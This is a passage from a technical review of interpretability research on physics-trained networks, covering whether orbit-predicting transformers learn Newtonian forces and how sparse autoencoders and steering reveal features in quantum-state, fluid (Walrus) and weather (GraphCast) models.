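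The results were much weaker with damping. The encoding score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, close to the 0.51 for the linear multistep method, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers suggest that these networks may use a method that was not among those tested. The researchers had also shortened the time steps for these experiments, which makes approximate methods more accurate.

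Transformers trained only on springs that oscillate as they settle could also predict the motion of springs damped too heavily to oscillate. The textbook formulas for the two cases look quite different, so the networks probably use a step-by-step rule that covers both.

### Ten million solar systems

Those networks were tiny and received velocities as well as positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions alone. A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. The team asked whether learning to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would lead such a network to Newton's mechanics.

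The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The planets followed ellipses and did not pull on one another. The sequences listed every body's position, weekly for half the systems and every six months for the other half. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a *token*, a separate symbol like a word in a language model. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well.

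The trained network predicted held-out positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A planet moves so little between observations that even repeating its previous position would score about 0.998, judging from the errors that Vafa and colleagues list for simple baselines. Compared with that baseline, the network's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

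### The inductive bias probe

Any method that learns from a few examples must have an *inductive bias*, a tendency that determines what it predicts for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions on a new task should depend on the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They tested this by *fine-tuning* a network, which means training it further on a small dataset for a new task.

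In a simpler system, a walker moves along a line of five cells, and the network sees only the moves (left, right or stay). "Right, stay" and "stay, right" end in the same cell. The researcher randomly labels each cell 0 or 1 and fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences, then repeats this with new random labels, for 100 datasets in total. If the network relies on the walker's position, it should always give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same cell, and often give different answers for sequences that end in different cells.

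A transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

For the orbits, each new task was a random linear function of the Newtonian state. Vafa and colleagues again made 100 datasets of 100 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. For two held-out inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, they measured how far apart the copies' predictions were on average:

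$$d(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat{m}_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. They compared this with the same measure for an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state as its input. If the network extrapolated from the state, the two measures would agree, and a plot of one against the other would follow the diagonal. It did not. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

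The orbital version has a weakness that the five-cell version lacks. A planet's position and velocity can be converted, without losing information, into the shape of its ellipse and its place along it. A linear function of position and velocity is a nonlinear function of these orbital quantities, so a network that stored the orbital quantities could do badly on this probe even if it held everything needed to compute the Newtonian state.

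### Five formulas in place of Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors in our solar system, giving it the correct vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle did well by averaging the vectors at the two labelled points whose true states were most similar to that of the point being predicted.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then drew five random samples of its predictions for other systems, each with 1,000 predictions, called each sample a "galaxy", and ran symbolic regression on each. In the formulas, $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ is the star's mass, and $r$ is the distance between them.

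| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 (rearranged) | $\dfrac{r\,\big(1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24))\big)}{1 + m_2 r}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 can only take values between 0.54 and 1, while the true force varies by many orders of magnitude. The formula for galaxy 2 is nearly constant because no planet in the simulation is heavier than 0.001 solar masses. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions, and the search returned whatever happened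 to fit each sample slightly better. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

This test also depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its orbit. The force is proportional to that mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000. But the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so it has almost no effect on the positions in this simulation. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by labelling two points in every test orbit.

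They trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and their motion reveals both masses. Symbolic regression on this network's predictions gave $m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong, so the missing mass cannot be the whole explanation. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had a length of 1.

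A small further experiment tested whether three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) could predict the size of the force along an orbit. The prompt listed 450 positions and gave the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most predictions for the remaining points were poor, but the experiment covered only five solar systems.

It is unclear what the orbit network used instead. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to output the board. These networks often reconstructed the wrong board, but it frequently allowed the same next moves as the true one. The orbit network may also have kept only the distinctions it needed to predict the next item.

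### What tokens do to space

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied with *From Kepler to Newton*, which argued that the set-up had prevented the transformer from learning forces. Their first objection was to the tokens. Neighbouring bins are only 0.014 AU apart, but the network starts by representing them with unrelated random lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and has to learn from the data which of the 7,000 bins are close together.

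Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings in the trained network that Vafa's team had released. The probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Since the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, the orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

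To see what improves this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of bins $V$ and training tokens $D$. The error followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the data cuts the error by a factor of about 2.2, and halving the number of bins cuts it by about 2.5. Using more than about eight numbers per embedding made little difference. With 7,000 bins, the improvement from more data slowed markedly for the largest datasets tested.

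The embeddings are only the first step, and the network's accurate predictions show that later layers recover position much more precisely than the probe did. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the poor map a deal breaker on the grounds that a network cannot calculate a force without accurate distances. They do accept that the map might exist in a non-linear form.

Tokens also hide small accelerations. If Earth's last weekly step continued in a straight line, the next position would be off by about 0.0145 AU, almost exactly one bin. For Neptune, the error would be about a thousandth of a bin. Gravity's effect on a distant planet therefore appears only over many observations, which favours a network that fits a curve to a long stretch of the orbit.

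### Continuous values and noisy training

Continuous coordinates avoid both problems because nearby positions enter the network as nearby numbers. But they had performed worse than bins for Vafa's team, and Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. A network that generates an orbit step by step takes its own slightly wrong predictions as input, so the errors grow. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. With continuous values, the simulated planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity.

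The remedy was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect input. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated ellipses around a fixed star, giving the network 50 positions as context and having it generate the next 50. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With well-chosen noise, networks that used continuous values made smaller errors than token networks for every amount of training data. Without noise, they did worse than the best token networks when there was a lot of data, as in Vafa's experiment.

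### Why two positions are enough

Newton's law of motion is a second-order equation, meaning that it specifies an acceleration. To predict what happens next, one needs the present position and velocity. Two recent positions supply both, because their difference divided by the time step gives the velocity. For a small time step, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{r_n^3}\,\mathbf{r}_n.$$

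The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third adds the pull of the star, whose mass is $M$.

In this example, a planet circles a star at a radius of 1, with $GM = 1$ and a time step of 0.2, the values in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. If the planet was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ one step ago and is now at $(1, 0)$, moving in a straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$ at the next step. Gravity shifts this point by 0.04 towards the star, to $(0.980, 0.199)$, which matches the true position to three decimal places. If the two known positions are exact, older ones add no information.

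Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length and used linear probes to look for the size and components of the force and for quantities that describe the ellipse. The ellipse quantities were its long and short half-axes and the *Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector*, which points along the long axis and stays constant throughout the orbit.

| Context length | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
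| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short-context network is called Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. In a similar result for magnets, Arnold and Schäfer found that improving a classifier at its task moved it away from the quantity physicists wanted.

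The contrast between the two networks is convincing, but the near-perfect score for force is weaker evidence than it looks. By the equation above, the acceleration is $(\mathbf{r}_{n+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_n + \mathbf{r}_{n-1})/\Delta t^2$, a weighted sum of the output and the two inputs. If a linear probe can read all three positions from a layer, it can also read the components of the force there, whatever method the network used. The size of the force is a better test, because no weighted sum of positions gives it.

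The names also make the difference seem larger than it is. Given the masses, the semi-major axis of an ellipse determines the planet's energy, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector is conserved under Newton's inverse-square law. A network that encodes these quantities has learned real physics, even if it hasn't learned the force.

Liu and colleagues also kept $GM$ at 1 in every orbit, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in Vafa's data. A network cannot infer that mass from two positions, because it needs at least a third to measure the acceleration. Liu's team relied on linear probes, so they did not test whether the network uses the force. Their success therefore does not show that a short-context network would pass the inductive bias probe.

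### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

*The Observer Effect in World Models* objects to using fine-tuning to test whether a network has learned physics. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a researcher who finds no physics afterward may have destroyed it. The paper proposes freezing the network and fitting a single linear probe to its activations instead.

The researchers repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size. They measured how well each method predicted forces in 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

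| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

They also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers hardly changed, but the activations in the deeper layers changed a lot. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, which contained only one star mass, so the network could reduce its loss without keeping a general representation of the force.

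This explanation fits Vafa's test on our solar system, which has one star, but not the test that produced the five formulas, because the stars in that test ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The comparison in the table also seems uneven. The linear probe was trained on 10,000 varied orbits, so some of its advantage may come from better data rather than from leaving the network frozen.

The frozen network's physics was also approximate. For our solar system, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the average error for Uranus was about 70%. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave several candidate formulas. The simplest was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, a force that grows with distance. The preferred one contained an inverse-square term, $0.1/r^2$, as Newton's law requires, but also a sine term that the researchers treat as noise.

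Still, a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the raw input, is strong evidence that the transformer encodes much of the information about force. It also weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that tokens make this encoding impossible. So the strongest reading of Vafa's result, that a transformer trained on orbits encodes nothing resembling a force, is probably wrong.

Vafa and colleagues made a narrower claim, however, which still holds. Their probe measures how a network adapts to new tasks, because that is how people use foundation models. If fine-tuning on a small dataset erases the force, the network does not then extrapolate by Newton's law, even if its activations encoded the force beforehand. They also anticipated the alternative test, pointing out that an ordinary probe cannot show which of many decodable quantities a network uses.

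Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports a test on a supernova simulation that the original networks predicted badly. A probe on the frozen network failed to recover the energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network the answer.

The orbital result has already become a standard example. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call it the starkest case of a gap between prediction and explanation. They infer that explanatory structure must come from the training process, because interpretability methods cannot extract what a network never learned. The effect of context length supports their claim about training, but the frozen probe suggests that this network had learned more than they assume.

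A researcher could help settle the dispute by fitting only a linear readout to the network's frozen activations on Vafa's 100 small datasets. The fit would need a penalty on large weights because there are more activations than examples. If the predictions matched the oracle's, the original failure would lie in the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the network's internal representation would itself be a poor basis for learning Newtonian quantities from a few examples.

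## Features inside quantum-state, fluid and weather models, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the linear probes used on the orbit transformers, a sparse autoencoder can find features without a quantity chosen in advance. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used sparse autoencoders on networks that represent quantum magnets, fluids and the weather, and compared the features with known physics. In several cases they also steered the network to see whether the features affected its output.

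### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the list of activations at one layer for one input. The sparse autoencoder converts it into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ and then tries to rebuild it:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \sum_k z_k \mathbf{f}_k + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $\mathbf{f}_k$ is a feature, a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, and $z_k$ is the strength of that feature for this input. Training adjusts the weights, biases and features to minimise

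$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{inputs}} \Big(\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|\Big).$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. The features must have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the second term by lengthening the features and shrinking their strengths.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together rebuild the activations exactly with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third rebuilds them exactly on its own with a strength of 5, so the penalty is lower. Training therefore tends to produce a feature for the direction (0.6, 0.8) if some physical situation often pushes the activations that way.

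A common variant, called *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths for each input.

### Networks that represent quantum magnets

A chain of 40 quantum spins has no definite arrangement until someone measures it. Its state assigns a number, the *amplitude* $\psi(\boldsymbol{\sigma})$, to each of the $2^{40}$ (about $10^{12}$) possible arrangements $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, and $|\psi(\boldsymbol{\sigma})|^2$ is the probability of measuring that arrangement. A *neural quantum state* is a network that takes an arrangement and returns its amplitude, so there is no need to store every amplitude.

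Qi and Earls (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States*, used small transformers for this. The transformer goes through the chain site by site and gives the probability of each spin, given the spins before it. The product of these probabilities is $|\psi(\boldsymbol{\sigma})|^2$. The energy of the chain is

$$H = -J\sum_i \sigma^z_i\sigma^z_{i+1} - h\sum_i \sigma^x_i.$$

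The first term is the Ising energy. The second describes a sideways magnetic field of strength $h$, which mixes the up and down spin states. With $J = 1$, the chain is ordered when $h$ is below 1 and disordered when $h$ is above 1.

The network learned without a training dataset. It generated arrangements from its own probabilities, and training adjusted its weights to lower the energy estimated from those arrangements, with the aim of reaching the *ground state*, the state with the lowest possible energy. The training objective did not explicitly include magnetisation.

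Qi and Earls then sampled 20,000 arrangements and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the 64 activations at each site in the last layer. They averaged each feature's strength over all the sites to get one number per feature for each arrangement. They then looked for the feature that correlated best with each physical quantity.

| System | Physical quantity | Correlation with the best feature |
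|---|---|---|
| Chain, $h = 1.5$ (disordered) | Magnetisation, with its sign | 0.99 |
| Chain, $h = 1$ (critical point) | Size of the magnetisation | 0.98 |
| Chain, $h = 0.5$ (ordered) | Half-chain correlator | −0.97 |
| Chain changing over time, $h = 1.5$ | Magnetisation, with its sign | Size above 0.92 throughout |
| Heisenberg antiferromagnet, 6 × 6 | Staggered magnetisation | −0.97 |

The half-chain correlator is the average product of each spin with the spin 20 sites away. A negative correlation only means the feature weakens as the quantity grows. In an untrained network, the best correlation with the magnetisation at $h = 1.5$ was 0.16.

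In the chain that changes over time, all the spins start pointing down, and training makes the network's weights follow the equations of quantum mechanics from moment to moment. Qi and Earls trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the whole period, and a single feature tracked the magnetisation throughout, even as the network's weights changed.

The *Heisenberg antiferromagnet* is a harder, two-dimensional case in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. The spins would cancel in an ordinary average, so the order parameter is the *staggered magnetisation*, the average taken after reversing the sign of every other spin in a chessboard pattern.

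### What the correlations can distinguish

Qi and Earls argue that neural quantum states are an ideal setting for testing interpretability methods. There is no dataset, so the features cannot simply reflect patterns in one. The candidate quantities have exact definitions, and exact results are available for comparison in the case of the chain. The effect of steering is a measurable physical quantity, whereas in a language model a researcher has to choose a measure of behaviour.

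These advantages don't remove the problem of correlated quantities. The magnetisation at $h = 1.5$ is the clearest example. If a feature recorded only whether one spin points up, averaging it over the sites would give the fraction of up spins, which is the magnetisation apart from scale and offset. The researchers' averaging could therefore have produced the magnetisation from features that each describe a single site. The comparison with the untrained network shows that such a feature does not appear without training, but it does not show that the trained network computes an average.

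In the ordered chain, the half-chain correlator is nearly the same quantity as the magnetisation. At $h = 0.5$, the exact magnetisation of a very long chain is $(1 - h^2)^{1/8} \approx 0.965$, so on average fewer than one of the 40 spins points against the rest. If $n$ spins do, the size of the magnetisation is $1 - n/20$, and the correlator is $1 - n/10$ unless two of those spins are exactly 20 sites apart. Outside that exception, the correlator is a linear function of the magnetisation's size, so a feature that tracks one also tracks the other. In this phase, a count of the spins pointing against the rest would match the feature almost as well as the correlator does, though Qi and Earls find the correlator's match remarkable because it is a non-linear function of the spins.

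The result at the critical point is harder to explain this way. If some sampled chains point up and others down, no average of single-spin values gives the size of the magnetisation, so the network or the sparse autoencoder must have combined information from several sites.

### Should the energy have changed?

Qi and Earls steered the network by multiplying the strength of the best feature by a factor $\alpha$, leaving the other strengths unchanged, and passing the rebuilt activations to the output layer. As $\alpha$ increased, the magnetisation at $h = 1.5$ and the correlator at $h = 0.5$ changed smoothly and in one direction, while the energy changed by less than 0.02%. Qi and Earls take this as a sign that the intervention affects only the target quantity.

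However, the energy of a ground state should hardly change under any small intervention. Suppose steering mixes the ground state $\psi_0$ with a little of some other state $\psi_1$ at right angles to it:

$$\tilde\psi = \cos\varepsilon\;\psi_0 + \sin\varepsilon\;\psi_1.$$

The energy becomes

$$\tilde{E} = E_0 + \sin^2\!\varepsilon\,(E_1 - E_0),$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the energies of the two states. For small $\varepsilon$, this change is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Other quantities, such as the magnetisation, can change in proportion to $\varepsilon$ itself, which is much larger.

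When a single spin in a sideways field tilts slightly from its ground state, its magnetisation changes much more than its energy. The ground state points along the field. If the spin tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards "up", its magnetisation is $\sin\theta$ and its energy is $-h\cos\theta$. A tilt of 0.02 radians raises the magnetisation from 0 to 0.02 and changes the energy by 0.02%. In a chain where aligned neighbours have lower energy, tilting all the spins together raises the energy even less.

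The steered states were close enough to the original ones for this argument to apply. Qi and Earls reused the original arrangements and gave each a new weight to match the steered probabilities. The effective sample size stayed above 90% of the original, which is only possible if the probabilities had changed little. The near-constant energy is therefore expected and does not show that the feature is special. It would be more informative to steer along other features or random directions, changing the state by the same amount, and compare how much the magnetisation changes each time.

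The chain that changes over time would also allow a better energy test. With all its spins down, its energy is −40, far above the ground state's energy of about −67. Because this state isn't at an energy minimum, a careless intervention could change its energy in proportion to $\varepsilon$. When Qi and Earls steered this chain, tripling the feature's strength made the magnetisation leave its starting value sooner, and reversing the feature's sign kept the spins aligned for longer. But they report the energy only for the ground states of the Ising chain.

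The choice of layer also makes the steering test easier to pass. The output layer uses a single weighted sum of the 64 activations to calculate the probability that the next spin points up, so rescaling any feature that contributes to this sum will change the magnetisation. The experiment shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the network used the magnetisation to compute it. Steering an earlier layer would be a stricter test, and Qi and Earls list a layer-by-layer analysis as future work.

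They also suggest steering a network to match a measured quantity without changing its energy. This is risky because the energy minimum is flat. At $h = 1.5$ the exact ground state has no magnetisation, so steering the magnetisation away from zero makes the state less accurate, and the error is hard to detect from the energy.

### Adding a vortex to Walrus

*Walrus* is a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar systems evolve. The Polymathic AI collaboration developed it and trained it on nineteen kinds of physical system, including plasmas, sound waves and exploding stars. In *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025), some members of the collaboration tested whether they could control the model's predictions.

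They did not use a sparse autoencoder. Instead, they compared activations from two groups of simulations of *shear flow*, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. In 18 of the simulations the boundary between layers rolled up into vortices, and in the other 10 the flow stayed smooth. They recorded the activations in the last of the model's 40 blocks, put them on a common scale, averaged them within each group, and subtracted:

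$$\Delta = \text{average with vortices} - \text{average without vortices}.$$

While Walrus was making a new prediction, they added this direction to its activations $\mathbf{a}$ at every step,

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta,$$

and then rescaled the result to the original length of $\mathbf{a}$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering.

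Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed them. Adding it to a smooth flow produced well-formed vortices at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 to 0.5. Fear and colleagues consider the second result more convincing because Walrus predicts the change from one moment to the next. Merely suppressing those changes would leave the flow in its smooth starting state, which would look as if the vortices had been removed.

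They found two more directions in the same way. One came from simulations with high and low diffusion, and adding it blurred the boundary between the fluids. The other came from identical simulations sampled at two different frame rates, and adding it made a vortex form earlier.

The most surprising results came from applying the shear-flow directions to other systems. The original $\Delta$ has a separate value for each position in the flow, so for most of these tests the researchers averaged it over all positions, which left one number per channel and removed any spatial pattern.

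| System | Direction added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Colliding gases | Vortex | More and larger rotating regions, especially along shock fronts |
| Colliding gases | Speed | Shock fronts move faster |
| Two reacting chemicals | Vortex | Small moving spots turn into spirals |

Subtracting a direction had the opposite effect in the first three cases. The chemical system has no rotating fluid, so Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation.

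The evidence doesn't fully support that interpretation. The chemical system can form spots, spirals or mazes depending on its settings, so a disturbance that acts like a change of settings could turn one pattern into another even if it doesn't represent rotation. Adding random directions of the same length would show how easily this happens.

Fear and colleagues question whether their steered flows are physically realistic. They ask whether Walrus introduces a valid disturbance and then simulates its natural growth, follows a modified but consistent physics, or just changes the picture to look more like a vortex. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, producing one required steering so strong that it badly distorted the velocity and pressure fields. The evidence that the fields remain consistent comes mostly from looking at images. A simple numerical check would be to test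 whether the steered shear flow still conserves volume, as the simulated fluid must.

Keeping the spatial pattern in $\Delta$ caused another problem. Subtracting the vortex direction turned high pressure into low and low into high, when it should have flattened the pressure field. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting the direction both increased convection. Averaging over positions removed these effects.

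The choice of simulations may explain this. The two groups cover the same range of Reynolds numbers, which measure how weak the viscosity is. They differ in their Schmidt numbers, which affect how a dye spreads through the fluid but not the flow itself. So the vortices probably depended on how each simulation started, including where its layers were. The difference between the group averages would then contain a pattern of particular vortices in particular places, and subtracting it would produce its mirror image.

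### Looking for enstrophy in shear flow

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examined the same model on the same kind of flow but with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on the 20th block, using the TopK method with 32 active features at a time out of 22,528. Such a long list needs some way of choosing which features to inspect, and they ranked them by their correlation with *enstrophy*,

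$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\omega$ is the local rate of rotation. Enstrophy measures the total amount of rotation in the flow, whichever way it turns.

For one reference simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's strength over the whole flow at every moment and calculated the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy. The highest correlation was 0.85. To see what chance could produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time, and 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. About 10% of all the features exceeded this threshold (6% according to a figure caption), so they conclude that enstrophy does not single out the important features.

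The flow itself explains much of this. Nothing stirs the fluid after the start, so viscosity makes the enstrophy fall steadily. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a feature's rank correlation with any steadily falling quantity is the same as its rank correlation with time, with the sign reversed. Kinetic energy also falls steadily in this flow and would give the same score of 0.85. Shuffling the values destroys the steady trend, so any feature that gradually weakens during the simulation can exceed the threshold.

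In maps of feature activity from two simulations with different viscosities, the top ten features were active in very similar places at an early moment. One feature was active in one set of fluid layers, and another was active in the layers between them. This similarity had mostly disappeared by the later snapshots. Features changed their apparent role from one moment to the next, and vortices of similar shape did not activate the same features. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no clear pattern.

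The early agreement may be weak evidence about dynamics, because the flow at that stage still consists of nearly parallel layers. Features that respond to a layer's colour or direction of motion would look alike in any simulation with a similar layout.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald propose two explanations for the later loss of structure. One is that Walrus distorts the flow, leaving less coherent structure to represent. Its predictions did have too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones, but each prediction started from the correct simulated flow, so these distortions could not build up over successive steps. The other explanation is that Walrus spreads its representation of the flow over many weakly active features. This fits the set-up better, although they did not test it. They say the cause could also be the sparse autoencoder, the choice of a single layer, or the ranking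 by enstrophy.

These findings are compatible with the steering results. Fear and colleagues studied the last block and used labels for which flows had vortices, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied a middle block without such labels. A model can have a direction that separates two groups of flows without having a single sparse feature for vortices. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not change any features, so their study does not show whether Walrus uses them. Other researchers studied this question in the fluid model Poseidon-B.

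### Storms and sea ice in GraphCast

*GraphCast* is a weather model from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. It learned from about 40 years of *reanalysis* data, which combine past observations with a conventional weather model to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with a list of 512 activations. Neighbouring points exchange information through 16 layers.

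MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK sparse autoencoders on the eighth layer of GraphCast. Many of the features followed daily or yearly cycles. Some were active over deserts in the early morning, others over rainforests during the day, and one closely followed the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Other features marked points of the model's mesh and had no obvious connection with the weather. Sparse autoencoders fitted to an untrained GraphCast also showed daily and yearly cycles, so the presence of a cycle is not enough to show that the model learned it.

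Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model must infer it from the atmosphere, but note that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that tracked only the polar seasons would look similar. Comparing years with unusually large and small amounts of ice would show whether the features track the ice or just the season.

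The researchers checked the storm features against an independent dataset in which people had marked tropical cyclones, *atmospheric rivers* (long bands of moist air) and *blocking events* (stationary pressure patterns that hold up the weather). They fitted a separate probe to each feature, so each probe had to recognise the event from that feature alone. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events found. A perfect score is 1.

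| Event | Best single feature | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Atmospheric river | Above 0.30 in all but one of the sparse autoencoders | 0.30 |
| Blocking event | 0.1 | Not reported |

The cyclone feature scored 0.48 even though points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1. A feature that found half the cyclone points, with one false alarm for every correct detection, would score 0.5. The cyclone feature was active in all the main cyclone regions and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. For atmospheric rivers, all but one of the sparse autoencoders beat the best single neuron, though MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron's score competitive. None of the sparse autoencoders had a convincing feature for blocking events.

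### Making a hurricane stronger

A feature that is active in hurricanes may represent something simpler, such as strong rotation outside the tropics. To test the feature's effect, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by $1 + \gamma$ during a ten-day forecast of Ida. They also added back the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the forecast. Qi and Earls did not add this part back in their quantum experiments.

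Increasing $\gamma$ strengthened the storm, and reducing it weakened the storm. Ida kept roughly its original path and faded after reaching land when $\gamma$ changed by up to 10% in either direction or was reduced by 50%. A 50% increase produced an unphysical runaway storm. Other cyclones responded similarly.

They then tested the steered forecasts against physical laws. Air must not appear or disappear, and the pressure at each height must roughly support the weight of the air above it. The forecasts largely met both requirements. A more specific test applies to the winds circling a hurricane:

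$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed at a distance $r$ from the eye, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ accounts for the Earth's rotation. $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, so the left side measures how steeply the pressure changes. For a wind of 40 metres per second 50 kilometres from the eye, at about Ida's latitude, the surface must rise 3.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind increases by 10%, the slope must increase by 20%.

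In the steered forecasts, for moderate values of $\gamma$, the wind speeds calculated from the pressure closely matched the predicted winds. A model that only exaggerated the winds would fail this test. The match is better evidence than the images from Walrus or the near-constant energy of the quantum chain, because the wind and pressure both had to change, and by related amounts.

This still does not prove that the feature represents a hurricane as such. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the later layers may have repaired the forecast. GraphCast learned from weather in which wind and pressure nearly always balance, so it might restore the balance after many different disturbances. Changing other features that are active in storms would help separate these explanations. If those changes also produced storms that stayed balanced but were altered in other ways, the balance would be a property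 of the whole model, and only the change in strength would be specific to this feature.

### When a vortex arrives too early or too late

Multiplying a feature makes sense when the aim is to change a hurricane's strength. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), Hu, Glatt and Liu instead aimed to correct a model's timing. They studied a *surrogate*, a network that imitates a slower fluid simulation, for the flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. Such a network can produce vortices of the right shape but gradually fall out of step with the real flow.

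Correcting the timing requires two features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like $\cos\omega t$ and $\sin\omega t$. Rotating this pair by an angle $\phi$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega t\\ \sin\omega t\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(\omega t + \phi)\\ \sin(\omega t + \phi)\end{pmatrix},$$

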